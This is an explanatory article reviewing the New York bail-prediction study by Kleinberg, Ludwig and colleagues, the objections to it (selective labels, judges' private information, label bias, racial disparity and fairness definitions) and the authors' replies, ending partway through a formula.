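# Critiques of Jens Ludwig's work on bail algorithms, and the authors' replies

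## The New York bail study and the objections to it

Jens Ludwig is an economist at the University of Chicago who mostly studies crime and the courts. In 2017 he and four coauthors reported that an algorithm trained on New York City court records could rank defendants by risk more accurately than the city's judges did when they decided whom to jail before trial. They calculated that a court following the algorithm's ranking could jail far fewer people with no rise in missed court dates. The result drew some objections to the study itself and many more to the whole class of statistical tools that includes its algorithm. Ludwig and his coauthors answered some of them in the original paper and others in later work.

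### What a bail hearing decides

In the United States, a defendant usually comes before a judge within 24 to 48 hours of arrest. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, the judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, attach conditions such as a location-monitoring device, demand cash bail as security, or refuse release. The hearing settles only whether the defendant will wait at home or in jail until the court decides guilt and any punishment.

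*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), the first version of the bail study, reports that jail stays in New York City averaged about two months and that jailing one person for a year cost around $30,000. It also cites research linking pretrial jail to a higher chance of conviction and worse job prospects afterwards. Nationally, people awaiting trial made up two thirds of the local jail population in 2016, according to a federal estimate cited in the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019).

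Most American judges may consider both the risk that the defendant will miss court and the risk that he will commit a new crime at this hearing, but New York judges could consider only the first. The rule in force during the study period, in the New York Criminal Procedure Law's *Application for recognizance or bail; rules of law and criteria controlling determination* (2010), required judges to consider how much control over a defendant was necessary to secure his attendance in court. They had to take into account his character and mental condition, job and finances, family ties, criminal record, and history of answering court dates, as well as the weight of the evidence and the sentence he might face, but only for what these factors implied about whether he would return to court.

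New York had considered the wider rule and rejected it. When the state rewrote its criminal procedure in the 1960s, a state commission proposed to allow preventive detention, which means jailing a person before trial because he poses a risk to public safety. The Center on the Administration of Criminal Law's *Preventive Detention in New York* (2017) recounts the debate. Supporters said that judges were already setting bail too high to pay in order to covertly detain people they thought dangerous, and that an open rule would at least allow a candid argument. Opponents called preventive detention unconstitutional, doubted that judges could tell who was dangerous, and expected courts to use the power against poor people and people of color. The 1970 statute did not mention preventive detention. Other states moved toward allowing it, especially after the Supreme Court upheld it in 1987. By 2017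 New York was one of four states that still kept dangerousness out of the bail decision, apart from an exception for certain domestic violence cases.

The judges in the study, which covers cases from 2008 to 2013, had much wider power to set bail than judges have now, because a 2019 reform abolished cash bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies. The reform did not change the purpose of bail. In *‘A Confusing Mess’*, the Bronx judge Jeffrey Zimmerman (2023) complained that legislators kept adding factors that plainly concern danger, such as a history of gun possession, while insisting that bail served only to bring defendants back to court.

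This narrow purpose makes bail decisions easier to study, and Kleinberg and colleagues say they chose bail for this reason. A New York bail judge has, at least formally, only one thing to predict. A judge who sentences a convicted person has to consider deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the chance of another offense, so a better forecast of reoffending would not by itself show that her sentences are wrong.

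### The data and the algorithm

The team consisted of two economists, Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan (then at Harvard), and three computer scientists, Jon Kleinberg of Cornell and Himabindu Lakkaraju and Jure Leskovec of Stanford. Their working paper appeared in February 2017. The final version, "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions", came out in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018 with slightly different figures.

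Ludwig and his coauthors began with all 1,460,462 arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Many never led to a bail decision, because police sent the person home with a ticket to appear later, or a court disposed of the case at the first hearing or adjourned it with a view to dismissal. That left 758,027 cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. About 83 percent of these defendants were men, 49 percent were African American and 33 percent were Hispanic. Roughly a third faced a charge of violent crime, usually simple assault.

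Before trial, 73.6 percent of defendants were released, and 15.2 percent of those released failed to appear for a required court date. The study treats the bail decision as a choice between release and jail, though judges often set a sum of money, and release then depends on whether the defendant can pay it. It therefore counts defendants who stayed in jail because they could not pay as jailed, along with those whom the judge refused to release.

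For each case, the authors gave the algorithm the current charge, the prior criminal record (including earlier failures to appear) and the defendant's age. They left out race and all demographic information other than age. The judges had more information. They knew all the charges, while the data gave details of only the most serious one, and they could see how a defendant behaved and what he was wearing. They also had a release recommendation from a local nonprofit, based on a six-item checklist that included whether the defendant had a telephone, a full-time occupation, an open criminal case, or someone coming to court to support him. The study therefore compares its algorithm with judges who already had a simple statistical aid, which makes them a somewhat stronger comparison than the phrase "human decisions" suggests.

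The method is called gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of simple questions, such as whether the defendant has missed court before, is under 25, or is charged with a felony. Each series of answers leads to a group of similar past cases, and the share of that group who failed to appear becomes the estimate for a new defendant with the same answers. One small tree gives crude estimates. Boosting adds a second small tree fitted to the first one's errors, then a third fitted to the errors that remain, and so on through a long sequence. The final prediction combines the outputs of all the trees.

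Training needs a measure of error, and the authors used a standard one:

L = −[y log(m) + (1 − y) log(1 − m)]

Here m is the predicted probability of failure to appear, and y is 1 if the defendant missed court and 0 if he did not. If he missed court, the penalty is about 0.11 for a forecast of 0.9 and about 2.30 for a forecast of 0.1, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes. The training algorithm searches for trees that make the total penalty small.

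A long enough sequence of trees will fit chance patterns in one dataset and then predict badly on the next. To guard against this, the authors divided the training cases into five parts, fitted trees of varying complexity on four of them, and kept the level of complexity that predicted best on the fifth. They then measured performance on cases not used in training. In the 2017 version, they trained on 443,751 cases, tested on 110,938, and held back another 203,338 for a final check after revisions were finished.

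The algorithm gives each defendant a risk score, which in this study is a probability between 0 and 1 that the person will fail to appear if released. Tools built for courtrooms often convert the probability into points. In *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, the journalist Corinne Ramey described a Brooklyn hearing with a later city tool, separate from the study's algorithm. On that tool, a high score meant the defendant was likely to return to court. The prosecutor wanted $15,000 bail for a man accused of choking his former girlfriend. The defense lawyer pointed to the man's score of 25 out of 25, and the judge released him without bail.

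Machine learning accounts for only part of the study's result. Logistic regression, a much older technique that weights a fixed list of factors, also outperformed the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the gain from boosted trees was about 25 percent larger than the gain from logistic regression, and that the trees' advantage in accuracy was clearest among defendants with the highest or lowest risk.

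### The headline results

The authors first examined how judges had treated the defendants with the highest risk scores. Among the riskiest 1 percent, the algorithm predicted that 62.6 percent would fail to appear. Judges released 48.5 percent of this group. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed court, a little below the forecast and more than three times the average for all released defendants.

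If judges were releasing high-risk defendants while jailing lower-risk ones, releasing defendants in a different order might reduce failures to appear. To estimate by how much, the authors ran a re-ranking simulation, in which the algorithm decides every case. It sorts all defendants by risk score and releases them from the lowest score upward until it reaches a chosen release rate. The authors then counted the failures to appear that would follow. For defendants whom the judges had released, they used the outcomes in court records. For those whom the judges had jailed, there was no such record (the selective labels problem), so the authors used the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

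Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation shows up to 24.7 percent less "crime" if the release rate stays where the judges had it, or up to 41.9 percent fewer people in jail if the "crime" rate stays the same. On average, the judges jailed about 26 of every 100 defendants, and about 11 of the rest missed court. Re-ranking defendants at the same release rate would reduce those 11 to between 8 and 9. Alternatively, the number in jail could fall from 26 to about 15, with 11 still missing court.

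In the New York results, "crime" means failure to appear. The authors adopted this usage for convenience and justified it in a footnote to the 2017 version, noting that skipping court can itself lead to a criminal charge. The headline reduction of a quarter is therefore in missed court dates, though a reader who knows only the abstract could easily take it to mean robberies and assaults committed by people on release. Re-arrest is a separate outcome, and 25.8 percent of released defendants were re-arrested before their cases ended, compared with 15.2 percent who missed court. The authors report that a ranking based only on failure to appear would also reduce every category of new crime, including violent crime.

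Ludwig and his coauthors repeated the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban counties. Most of those counties let judges consider public safety, so "crime" there includes both failure to appear and re-arrest. The gains were smaller than in New York, with 18.8 percent less "crime" at the same release rate or 24.5 percent fewer people jailed at the same "crime" rate. Finding gains in this sample too makes it less likely that the New York result depends on something peculiar to New York courts.

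Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in a footnote that their numbers were "not meant to suggest a policy in which algorithms actually make these decisions". They expected courts to use such predictions as an aid that judges would not always follow, and offered the figures as a measure of how much room there was for improvement. Ludwig has kept to that position. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, which returns to the same court records, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe a judge's complete compliance with a tool as a thought exercise.

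### The objections

The authors themselves raised one objection to the re-ranking simulation. A judge may learn something in the courtroom that is absent from the data and that makes a jailed defendant a worse risk than released defendants with similar records. Rambachan and Ludwig give family circumstances as an example.

Another objection concerns the outcome data that developers use to train these tools. If police and courts treat groups differently, their records will misstate how people in those groups behave, and a tool trained on the records will reproduce the error. In *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) relays this complaint about pretrial tools in general, using the commercial product COMPAS as its main example.

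A closely related fear is that risk scores will entrench racial disparity in who goes to jail. HRDAG cites a 2018 survey in which more than 80 percent of public defenders believed that the tools made disparities worse. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt wrote in 2015 that risk tools would "unquestionably aggravate the already intolerable racial imbalance" in American prisons. Ludwig and Mullainathan quote this line, then argue that such failures happen because the tools are badly built and that they can be avoided. Harcourt was criticizing risk assessment in general, since the New York study did not appear until two years later.

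The last objection is that a simulation in which judges always follow the algorithm cannot show what happens when they are free to ignore it. In a presentation on bail decisions in Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright lists the 2018 study among several that found algorithms can outperform human decisions, then asks what happens once humans are involved.

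## Past court records: do judges know something the algorithm does not?

Kleinberg and colleagues invented an example to show how information that only judges have could distort the study's results. Suppose that young defendants with a certain gang tattoo are very bad risks, that judges know this and never release them, and that court records do not mention tattoos. The records then show outcomes only for young defendants without the tattoo. An algorithm that learns from those outcomes will predict the same low risk for all young defendants. A court that followed it would also release those with the tattoo, and would see more missed court dates than Kleinberg and colleagues had calculated.

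Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, showed with a small example that the selective labels problem can reverse a ranking of risk. In their example, young men are the riskiest group, judges demand bail from all of them and release everyone else, and the data record age but not sex. The young people released are therefore all women, and 5 percent of them miss court, compared with 10 percent of older defendants. A researcher would conclude that young defendants are safer, although they are riskier on average, and might design a tool that releases young men and demands bail from older defendants.

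Court records lack outcomes only for the defendants whom judges jailed. If a judge released someone, a researcher can work out what jailing him would have prevented. The contraction test, the authors' main reply to the objection, therefore only simulates jailing more of the people whom judges released.

### The contraction test

The test depends on cases being assigned to judges quasi-randomly. In New York, which judge hears a bail case depends largely on who is working in the courtroom that day. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared judges only with others who sat in the same courthouse on the same day of the week in the same month. They used 577 such groups, each with at least five judges, and found no sign that lenient and strict judges within a group saw defendants with different records.

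They then sorted the judges in each group into fifths by release rate. The most lenient fifth released 82.9 percent of defendants. The second most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants and had 9.9 percent fewer failures to appear. Since both fifths saw similar defendants, that reduction measures the effect of the extra jailing.

The authors tested what the algorithm could have achieved from the same starting point. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated jailing them, riskiest first, removing each jailed person's missed court dates from the count. Raising the jailing rate by 2.8 percentage points cut failures to appear by 9.9 percent. Raising it by 6.6 points cut them by 20.1 percent, about twice the judges' reduction. The algorithm also beat the stricter judges, though by a narrower margin. The table compares each group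 with the most lenient fifth.

| Judges | Extra jailing (points) | Fall in failures to appear | Extra jailing for the same fall, by predicted risk (points) | Fall from the same extra jailing, by predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 2.8 | 20.1% |
| Middle fifth | 9.6 | 13.7% | 4.2 | 26.9% |
| Second strictest fifth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 6.8 | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 11.2 | 49.8% |

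The judges did worse because of whom they chose to jail. The algorithm would have made all of the second fifth's extra jailings among the riskiest 12 percent of defendants. The judges made only a third of them in that group, and the rest were spread across the risk range.

If stricter judges were jailing people with low risk scores because they had seen something alarming in the courtroom, such as tattoos, those jailings should have prevented a lot of missed court dates. But the extra jailings by the second fifth of judges prevented only about half as many as the algorithm's choices would have.

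The comparison is fair only if lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using unobserved information. If the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting tattoos, for example, they would already have detained the people whose high risk was hidden from the algorithm, and the algorithm would get credit for their skill. To check this, the authors trained a new algorithm only on people whom the most lenient judges had released, and used it to predict the behavior of people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges were better at using unobserved information, the algorithm would have underestimated the risk of the people released by stricter judges. Its predictions closely matched the actual outcomes across the whole range of risk.

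The authors also compared times and places in which the same judge released more or fewer people. If judges release more people when they see reassuring things in the courtroom, then defendants with equal risk scores should miss court less often when the judge's release rate is high. The authors found no such pattern. The estimated effect was 0.012, with a standard error just as large. But this check could miss a real effect, because a judge who releases more people for some other reason will release worse cases, which makes missed court dates more common, and the two effects could cancel out.

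The contraction test also covers fewer defendants than the headline results. It shows that judges choose badly when they jail additional people, but it cannot show anything about the 17.1 percent of defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The re-ranking simulation's jail share is about 15 percent, so a court could reach it only by releasing some of the people those judges jailed.

### Releasing people whom judges jailed

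For that step, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on imputation, which uses the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. The tattoo example is an objection to this method, and they offered two reasons to think the problem is limited.

At a constant release rate, re-ranking defendants by risk means jailing some high-risk people whom judges released and releasing the same number of lower-risk people whom judges jailed. Ludwig and his coauthors measured the two effects separately and found that jailing the high-risk people accounted for most of the reduction in missed court dates. They had real outcomes for this group because judges had released them.

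The other is a calculation that assumes jailed defendants were riskier than they looked. At each level of predicted risk, the authors kept the ordinary estimate for the share of people the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes are on record, and multiplied the risk of everyone beyond that share. Doubling that risk shrinks the reduction in failures to appear only from 24.7 to 21.2 percent, and tripling it shrinks the reduction to 18.4 percent. In the worst case, where all of these extra people would miss court, the authors report that re-ranking keeps 58.3 percent of its reduction in failures to appear and 44.2 percent of its reduction in the number of people jailed. That works out to 14.4 percent fewer failures to appear, or 18.5 percent fewer people in jail.

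Those two worst-case figures may be too high. The 2017 version also gives the underlying rates, which in the worst case are 10.49 failures per 100 defendants, compared with 11.34 under the judges, and 23.4 percent of defendants in jail, compared with 26.4 percent. These rates imply reductions of only about 7.5 percent in failures and 11 percent in jailing. Under the milder assumptions, the rates roughly match the reported reductions, so one set of worst-case numbers is probably a mistake, though both sets show some gain.

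Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turned this kind of check into a general method. For defendants with a given record, they write the true failure rate as

μ* = μ₁ + π₀ × δ

Here μ₁ is the rate at which released defendants missed court, π₀ is the share of defendants whom judges jailed, and δ is the rate at which jailed defendants would have missed court, minus μ₁. Suppose that 10 percent of released defendants with a given record miss court, that judges jail 30 percent of people with that record, and that 20 percent of the jailed would have missed court. The true rate is then 10 + 0.3 × 10, or 13 percent. Simple imputation sets δ to zero. Rambachan and his coauthors instead let the researcher choose limits for δ and report every answer consistent with them.

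Rambachan and colleagues note that the New York study reported a single point from the range its data allow. This is a fair complaint about the headline figures, but the study's authors had already varied their assumption about jailed defendants, and Rambachan and colleagues cite that calculation as a forerunner of their own method. They applied the method to loan applications at an Australian bank and did not produce a new estimate for bail. In the bank data, different limits on δ led to sizable differences in which applicants seemed risky.

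Jung and colleagues studied bail using 165,055 nonviolent cases from the prosecutor's office of a large city. They assumed that one hidden number per defendant could represent everything the judge saw that went unrecorded. This number could affect both the judge's decision and the defendant's chance of missing court, and they used the data to narrow down how strong those effects might be. As expected, the standard estimates were too optimistic for rules that release nearly everyone, and the uncertainty grew as a rule moved further from what judges did. But some algorithmic rules still released more people without bail than the judges had and produced fewer failures to appear. When Jung and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, hiding known facts from it, its ranges still covered the true answers.

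Their figures do not apply to New York, because they compared release without payment with a demand for bail, which a defendant may be able to pay. But one of their points applies to any risk ranking. If an algorithm understates everyone's risk by the same factor, its estimates are wrong but it still picks out the same riskiest tenth. Hidden information distorts a ranking only when it is concentrated in particular groups, as with the tattooed youths.

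Imputation matters most in the national replication. The federal dataset does not identify judges, so Kleinberg and colleagues could not use the contraction test to check the gains they estimated from imputed outcomes. They did have real outcomes for the people whom judges released. Judges released 52.5 percent of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, and 76.6 percent of those released missed court or were re-arrested. The replication is therefore good evidence that judges outside New York also release many people whose records indicate high risk, but weaker evidence of how much a court would gain by re-ranking everyone.

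### The predicted judge

Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether what judges see in the courtroom helps them. They trained another algorithm to predict the judge's decision instead of the defendant's behavior, using the same recorded facts and no data on who missed court. This "predicted judge" treats each case the way judges usually treat cases with that record, without access to the defendant's manner or appearance. If courtroom impressions are useful on balance, real judges should do better than the predicted judge.

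The judges did worse than the predicted judge, the model that imitates their decisions. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and achieved a 9.9 percent reduction. Starting from the people whom the most lenient judges had released, the predicted judge matched that reduction with 4.7 points of extra jailing, and with the full 6.6 points it achieved 13.4 percent. Across the four groups of stricter judges, it closed between a third and a half of the gap between the judges and the algorithm that predicts risk.

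Some of this could be a crowd effect, since the average of many people's judgments is often more accurate than most of the individual judgments. The authors therefore built a separate model to imitate each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also outperformed the stricter judges' actual decisions.

The authors conclude that the unobserved factors "create noise, not signal", which goes slightly further than the evidence. The comparison measures the net effect of everything that moves judges away from their usual pattern, including bad moods, defendants' clothes and real warning signs. A tattoo could be a perfect predictor in the few cases where it appears, and judges would still do worse overall if irrelevant impressions swayed them in many others. Some departures may not be predictions at all, as when a judge releases a parent whom she half expects to miss court. Still,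 the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that judges' private information makes up, on balance, for their mistakes with the recorded facts.

### Testing judges one at a time

The analyses so far pool judges together. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, argued that the original comparison supports conclusions about judges' mistakes only if all judges have the same priorities and equally good private information. He avoided that assumption by using the same New York records to test each of the 25 busiest judges separately.

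He first shows that if a judge's private information could be anything, no pattern of decisions can count as a mistake, because she might have had perfect foresight. The same is true if her priorities could depend on every fact in the file. So nobody can refute the claim that judges know something extra without first assuming limits on what they could know and care about.

Rambachan uses the quasi-random assignment of cases to judges to limit how much private information could explain, as an invented example shows. Suppose the most lenient judges see 100 defendants with low predicted risk and release 95, of whom 5 miss court. Even if all 5 of the defendants they jailed would also have missed court, that makes at most 10 of the 100. Because assignment is quasi-random, a stricter judge sees a similar 100. He releases 80, of whom 4 miss court, so at most 6 of the 20 he jailed, or 30 percent,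 would have missed court. If 40 percent of the high-risk defendants he releases miss court, he is jailing the wrong people. Private information can't explain his choices, provided he weighs the costs of jail and of a missed court date in the same way for both groups.

Judges may weigh those costs differently for different defendants, so Rambachan repeated the test while letting their priorities vary with a defendant's race, with race and age, or with race and whether the charge was a felony. At least 20 percent of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes in every version, and the figure reached 32 percent in one. These are lower bounds, corrected for the number of tests. The judges who made these mistakes acted as though the safest and riskiest defendants differed less in risk than they did. Their largest errors all involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and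 most of those errors involved Black defendants.

In a February 2024 report for the University of Chicago Crime Lab, Rambachan and Ludwig applied the same method to the same records. Their main estimates are the same, so the report is not independent confirmation, but it adds several checks. They tried a different limit on private information, under which jailed defendants could be at most a given multiple as risky as released defendants with similar records. They report that a large fraction of judges still failed across a range of multiples. When they counted re-arrest as well as failure to appear, at least 64 percent of the judges failed.

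They also describe how the test could mislead. Court records omit family circumstances, which a judge may care about for their own sake. If defendants with children at home miss court more often, and judges are also more reluctant to jail them, a judge could fail the test while predicting accurately.

A judge can pass the test without predicting accurately, because she passes if any private information within the limits could justify her decisions, whether or not she had it. When Rambachan and Ludwig looked only at defendants in the middle of the risk range, every judge passed.

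This difference between the extremes and the middle affects when replacing a judge would help. Rambachan compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's under different weightings of an unnecessary jailing against a missed court date, and scored both by the worst result consistent with the data. For judges who had failed the test, giving the algorithm only the cases at the extremes never lowered the score and raised it by up to 20 percent. Giving it all their cases helped under most weightings, but brought no gain or a loss when an unnecessary jailing counted 0.3 to 0.8 times as much as a missed court date. In some versions the loss reached 25 percent. For judges who had passed, giving the algorithm every case also lowered the score under some weightings.

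Rambachan suggests that these judges may have private information about ordinary cases, and that their priorities may be close enough to the policymaker's for that information to improve their decisions. If so, the original objection is right about many defendants in the middle of the range, though not about those at the extremes. But his scores are worst cases, so a lower score for the algorithm means only that a court could not rule out doing worse with it.

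## Bias audits: what the data record and who is scored as risky

The tests of judges' private information all depend on the recorded outcomes being correct, which critics concerned about racial bias doubt. Sandra Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) recounts Bernard Harcourt's argument that a long history of laws and policing directed at Black Americans led to higher rates of arrest, conviction and imprisonment among them. He concludes that criminal records correlate with race, so any tool that relies on them will burden Black defendants most.

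Mayson, a law professor, argues more broadly that all prediction is like a mirror, because it finds patterns in the past and projects them forward. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast will show more arrests of Black people in the future. Judges' predictions reflect the same past less clearly, so she does not think courts can escape the problem by going back to human judgment.

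These objections, like HRDAG's complaint about biased records, apply to risk assessment in general. Kleinberg and colleagues quote a 2010 version of Harcourt's argument and try to answer it. Mayson cites their study as one of several showing that equalizing results across groups reduces accuracy. Kristian Lum, who was HRDAG's lead statistician, warned in remarks quoted on downes.ca that developers "risk automating the exact same biases these programs are supposed to eliminate".

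### When arrest stands in for crime

Most tools meant to predict crime predict arrest, which is a poor measure of crime. According to FBI figures that Mayson cites, police in 2017 cleared 45.6 percent of violent offenses and 17.6 percent of property offenses by arrest. The Black arrest rate was at least twice the white rate for every category of offense except drunk driving, liquor violations and drunkenness. Some of that gap comes from policing. For example, Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black users far more often. Mayson acknowledges that rates of some crimes also differ between groups, because the social and economic conditions that lead to crime differ.

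Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the behavior it is meant to measure. Suppose that 20 percent of released defendants in each of two groups commit a crime, and that police arrest half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other. An algorithm trained on arrests will estimate the risk at 10 percent for the first group and 5 percent for the second. Checking its forecasts against arrest records will not reveal the mistake, because the forecasts match the records. Mayson makes the same point about tools that predict any arrest, citing Lum's *Limitations of mitigating judicial bias with machine learning* (2017).

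Bias can also enter through the inputs, the facts about a defendant that the algorithm uses to make its forecast. If police arrested someone five times for conduct they ignored in another neighborhood, his record makes him look worse than he is, even if the courts perfectly record the outcome that the algorithm predicts.

Judges' bias against Black defendants can lead an algorithm to give those defendants lower risk scores. If judges release Black defendants only when they seem unusually safe, the Black defendants in the training data will do better than white defendants with similar records. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite evidence that judges do hold Black defendants to a higher standard. Among defendants with similar chances of release, police re-arrested Black defendants less often than white ones.

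### What a missed court date measures

The main New York algorithm predicts failure to appear, an outcome recorded by courts rather than police. This avoids the most obvious form of label bias, but the inputs can still be biased because they include prior arrests and convictions. Kleinberg and colleagues approximated the algorithm's scores with a simple linear formula to see what drives them. In this formula, each earlier failure to appear adds about 2 percentage points to a defendant's predicted risk, while each earlier felony arrest lowers it by less than half a point, with the rest of the record held constant. Past attendance therefore seems to matter more than past arrests. But the formula accounts for only about half of the variation in scores, so arrests could matter in ways it doesn't capture.

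Kleinberg and colleagues call failure to appear "flight risk", which suggests intent, but the data record only whether a defendant missed court. A defendant who fled the state therefore counts the same as one who forgot the date or couldn't get time off work. A public defender quoted by HRDAG complained that risk tools tally risk factors without regard to why someone might miss court. The reason matters because a reminder or a ride might bring back a forgetful defendant but would do little to stop one who means to flee. The simulation compares only jail and release, so it cannot show how many missed dates a court could prevent by cheaper means. Mayson argues that courts should respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever they can, and that risk scores could help them do so.

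The study's other results depend more on police because they use re-arrest data. The national replication counts re-arrest as well as failure to appear, and the authors also used re-arrest in New York to check for what they call omitted payoff bias. Omitted payoff bias is the error of judging an algorithm on one outcome when the decision-maker or society also cares about others. A New York judge might care more about violence than about attendance, and release people who are likely to miss court but unlikely to hurt anyone.

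The authors found that ranking defendants by their risk of failure to appear, and releasing the same share as the judges did, would also cut re-arrests by 11.1 percent and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 percent. An algorithm trained on those three crimes would cut re-arrests for them by 57.3 percent, but would reduce missed court dates by only 3.4 percent. The choice of outcome matters, although both rankings did better than the judges on every outcome the authors measured. Label bias could distort the re-arrest figures, and the comparison cannot cover anything the data omit, such as a defendant's job or children.

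### Who would be jailed

A judge might also want racial equity. The algorithm does not use race, but its inputs can correlate with race, so Kleinberg and colleagues calculated the racial makeup of the jailed population in the re-ranking simulation at the judges' release rate. They also tried limiting how many Black and Hispanic defendants the algorithm could jail.

| Rule | Fall in missed court dates | Black share of jail | Hispanic share of jail | Combined share |
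|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| Algorithm, no limits | 24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% | 90.1% |
| Algorithm, judges' group shares | 24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| Algorithm, equal release rates | 23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% | 82.0% |
| Algorithm, lower of the two shares for each group | 22.7% | 48.8% | 31.6% | 80.4% |

Without limits, the algorithm slightly increases the minority share of the jail population. The authors describe the changes as very small given the sampling variability in their data. The changes are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the Black share rises by 2.5 points and the standard errors are only about 0.3 points. The figures imply that judges jailed 31.0 percent of Black defendants and 16.2 percent of those who were neither Black nor Hispanic, while the algorithm would jail 32.4 percent and 14.5 percent, respectively.

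According to the paper's abstract, the gains are possible while "significantly reducing the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail". This is true only when the algorithm is limited in how many Black and Hispanic defendants it can jail. The authors ranked each group separately by risk and simulated jailing the riskiest people first, stopping for Black and Hispanic defendants when each group reached its quota. The strictest limits add only about 0.2 missed court dates per 100 defendants compared with the unlimited algorithm, though this estimate relies on imputed outcomes for people whom judges jailed.

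Using the algorithm to jail fewer people, instead of to reduce missed court dates, could help minority defendants even if their share of the jail population stayed the same. With that share at about 90 percent, the number of Black and Hispanic people in jail would fall from about 23 to 14 per 100 defendants.

Equalizing results can have much greater downsides in other settings. Mayson describes a study in which the criminologist Richard Berk adjusted juvenile records so that an algorithm would predict violence for equal shares of Black and white youths. The algorithm then missed 92 percent of the white youths and 98 percent of the Black youths whom police re-arrested for violent crimes. Mayson points out that missing so many cases could particularly harm Black victims, since most violent crime occurs within racial groups.

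### Biased records and the use of race

In their 2021 article, Ludwig and Mullainathan treat algorithmic bias as largely a case of omitted payoff bias, in which society wants decisions to be fair as well as accurate but the builder measures only accuracy. They argue that better design can fix this. A builder can predict serious offenses, where police have less discretion, or use convictions instead of arrests. If several models are about equally accurate, the builder can choose the one with the fairest results. Officials can also adjust the results to suit local goals, using what the two economists call "equity knobs", such as the group limits in the New York simulation.

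Adjusting an algorithm's results changes who goes to jail but cannot recover unrecorded behavior. Mayson objects that without knowing the true rates of offending, a builder who adjusts the data or the algorithm to produce a preferred pattern is only guessing. Using other records may not solve the problem either. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* points out that convictions in England and Wales can also reflect human bias, and Ludwig and Mullainathan themselves cite evidence of bias in jury decisions. Arrests for serious offenses may involve less police discretion, but they also show some of the widest racial gaps. In the 2017 figures, the Black arrest rate for murder and robbery was about seven times the white rate.

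Ludwig and Mullainathan propose letting the algorithm use race. They imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of white residents are. An algorithm without access to race would have to treat every prior arrest as equally informative. Giving it race would let it learn that prior arrests are weaker evidence about minority defendants.

In an invented example, every defendant has one prior arrest. Of those whose arrest was genuine, 30 percent miss court, compared with 10 percent of those whose arrest was false. If all the white defendants' arrests were genuine, 30 percent of them miss court. If half of the minority defendants' arrests were false, 20 percent of them miss court. When the two groups are the same size, an algorithm that doesn't use race gives everyone a score of 25 percent, while one that uses race correctly gives white defendants 30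 percent and minority defendants 20 percent.

Suppose instead the algorithm predicts new arrests. The true rates of new crime are again 30 percent for white defendants and 20 percent for minority defendants. Police arrest everyone who commits a new crime, but half of the new arrests of minority defendants are false. The records will show new arrests for 30 percent of white defendants and 40 percent of minority defendants.

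| Outcome and group | True rate | Score without race | Score with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court, white | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Missed court, minority | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| New arrest, white | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| New arrest, minority | 20% | 35% | 40% |

Giving an algorithm access to race corrects its scores when only the inputs are biased, but makes the scores of minority defendants worse when the outcome is biased in the same way. The proposal therefore suits an algorithm that predicts missed court dates, provided that courts record attendance the same way for all racial groups. It would be a poor remedy for one trained on re-arrests in a city where re-arrests are biased in the same way as the inputs.

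### Equal scores and unequal errors

Even with perfect records, people can disagree about which scores are fair. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in a Florida county. Among defendants not re-arrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as high risk. The company that owns COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, since police re-arrested about 60 percent of the high-risk defendants in each. Mayson concludes that both sides had their facts right but measured equality differently.

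The company was appealing to calibration, which means that people with the same risk score have the same outcome rate, whatever their group. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that if two groups have different outcome rates, only a perfect predictor can have both calibration and equal false-positive rates. Mullainathan and Kleinberg helped prove this in 2016.

Risk scores can be perfectly calibrated and still give people who would behave the same way different chances of release. Suppose an algorithm estimates each defendant's chance of missing court at either 20 or 60 percent, and both scores are exactly right for two groups of 1,000 people. Group A has 750 people with the low score and 250 with the high score, while group B has 500 of each. The court releases only people with the low score. Among people who would miss court if released, it releases half of group A (150 of 300) and a quarter of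 group B (100 of 400). Among people who would attend, it releases 86 percent of group A and 67 percent of group B.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimated this kind of gap for New York. They used 595,186 cases with white or Black defendants from the same years as the bail study. Following Kleinberg and colleagues' method, they built their own algorithm from boosted trees and left out race. Their outcome was pretrial misconduct, meaning either failure to appear or re-arrest, so their results do not directly measure the original algorithm. They defined discrimination as

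Δ = (1 − μ) × g₀ + μ × g₁

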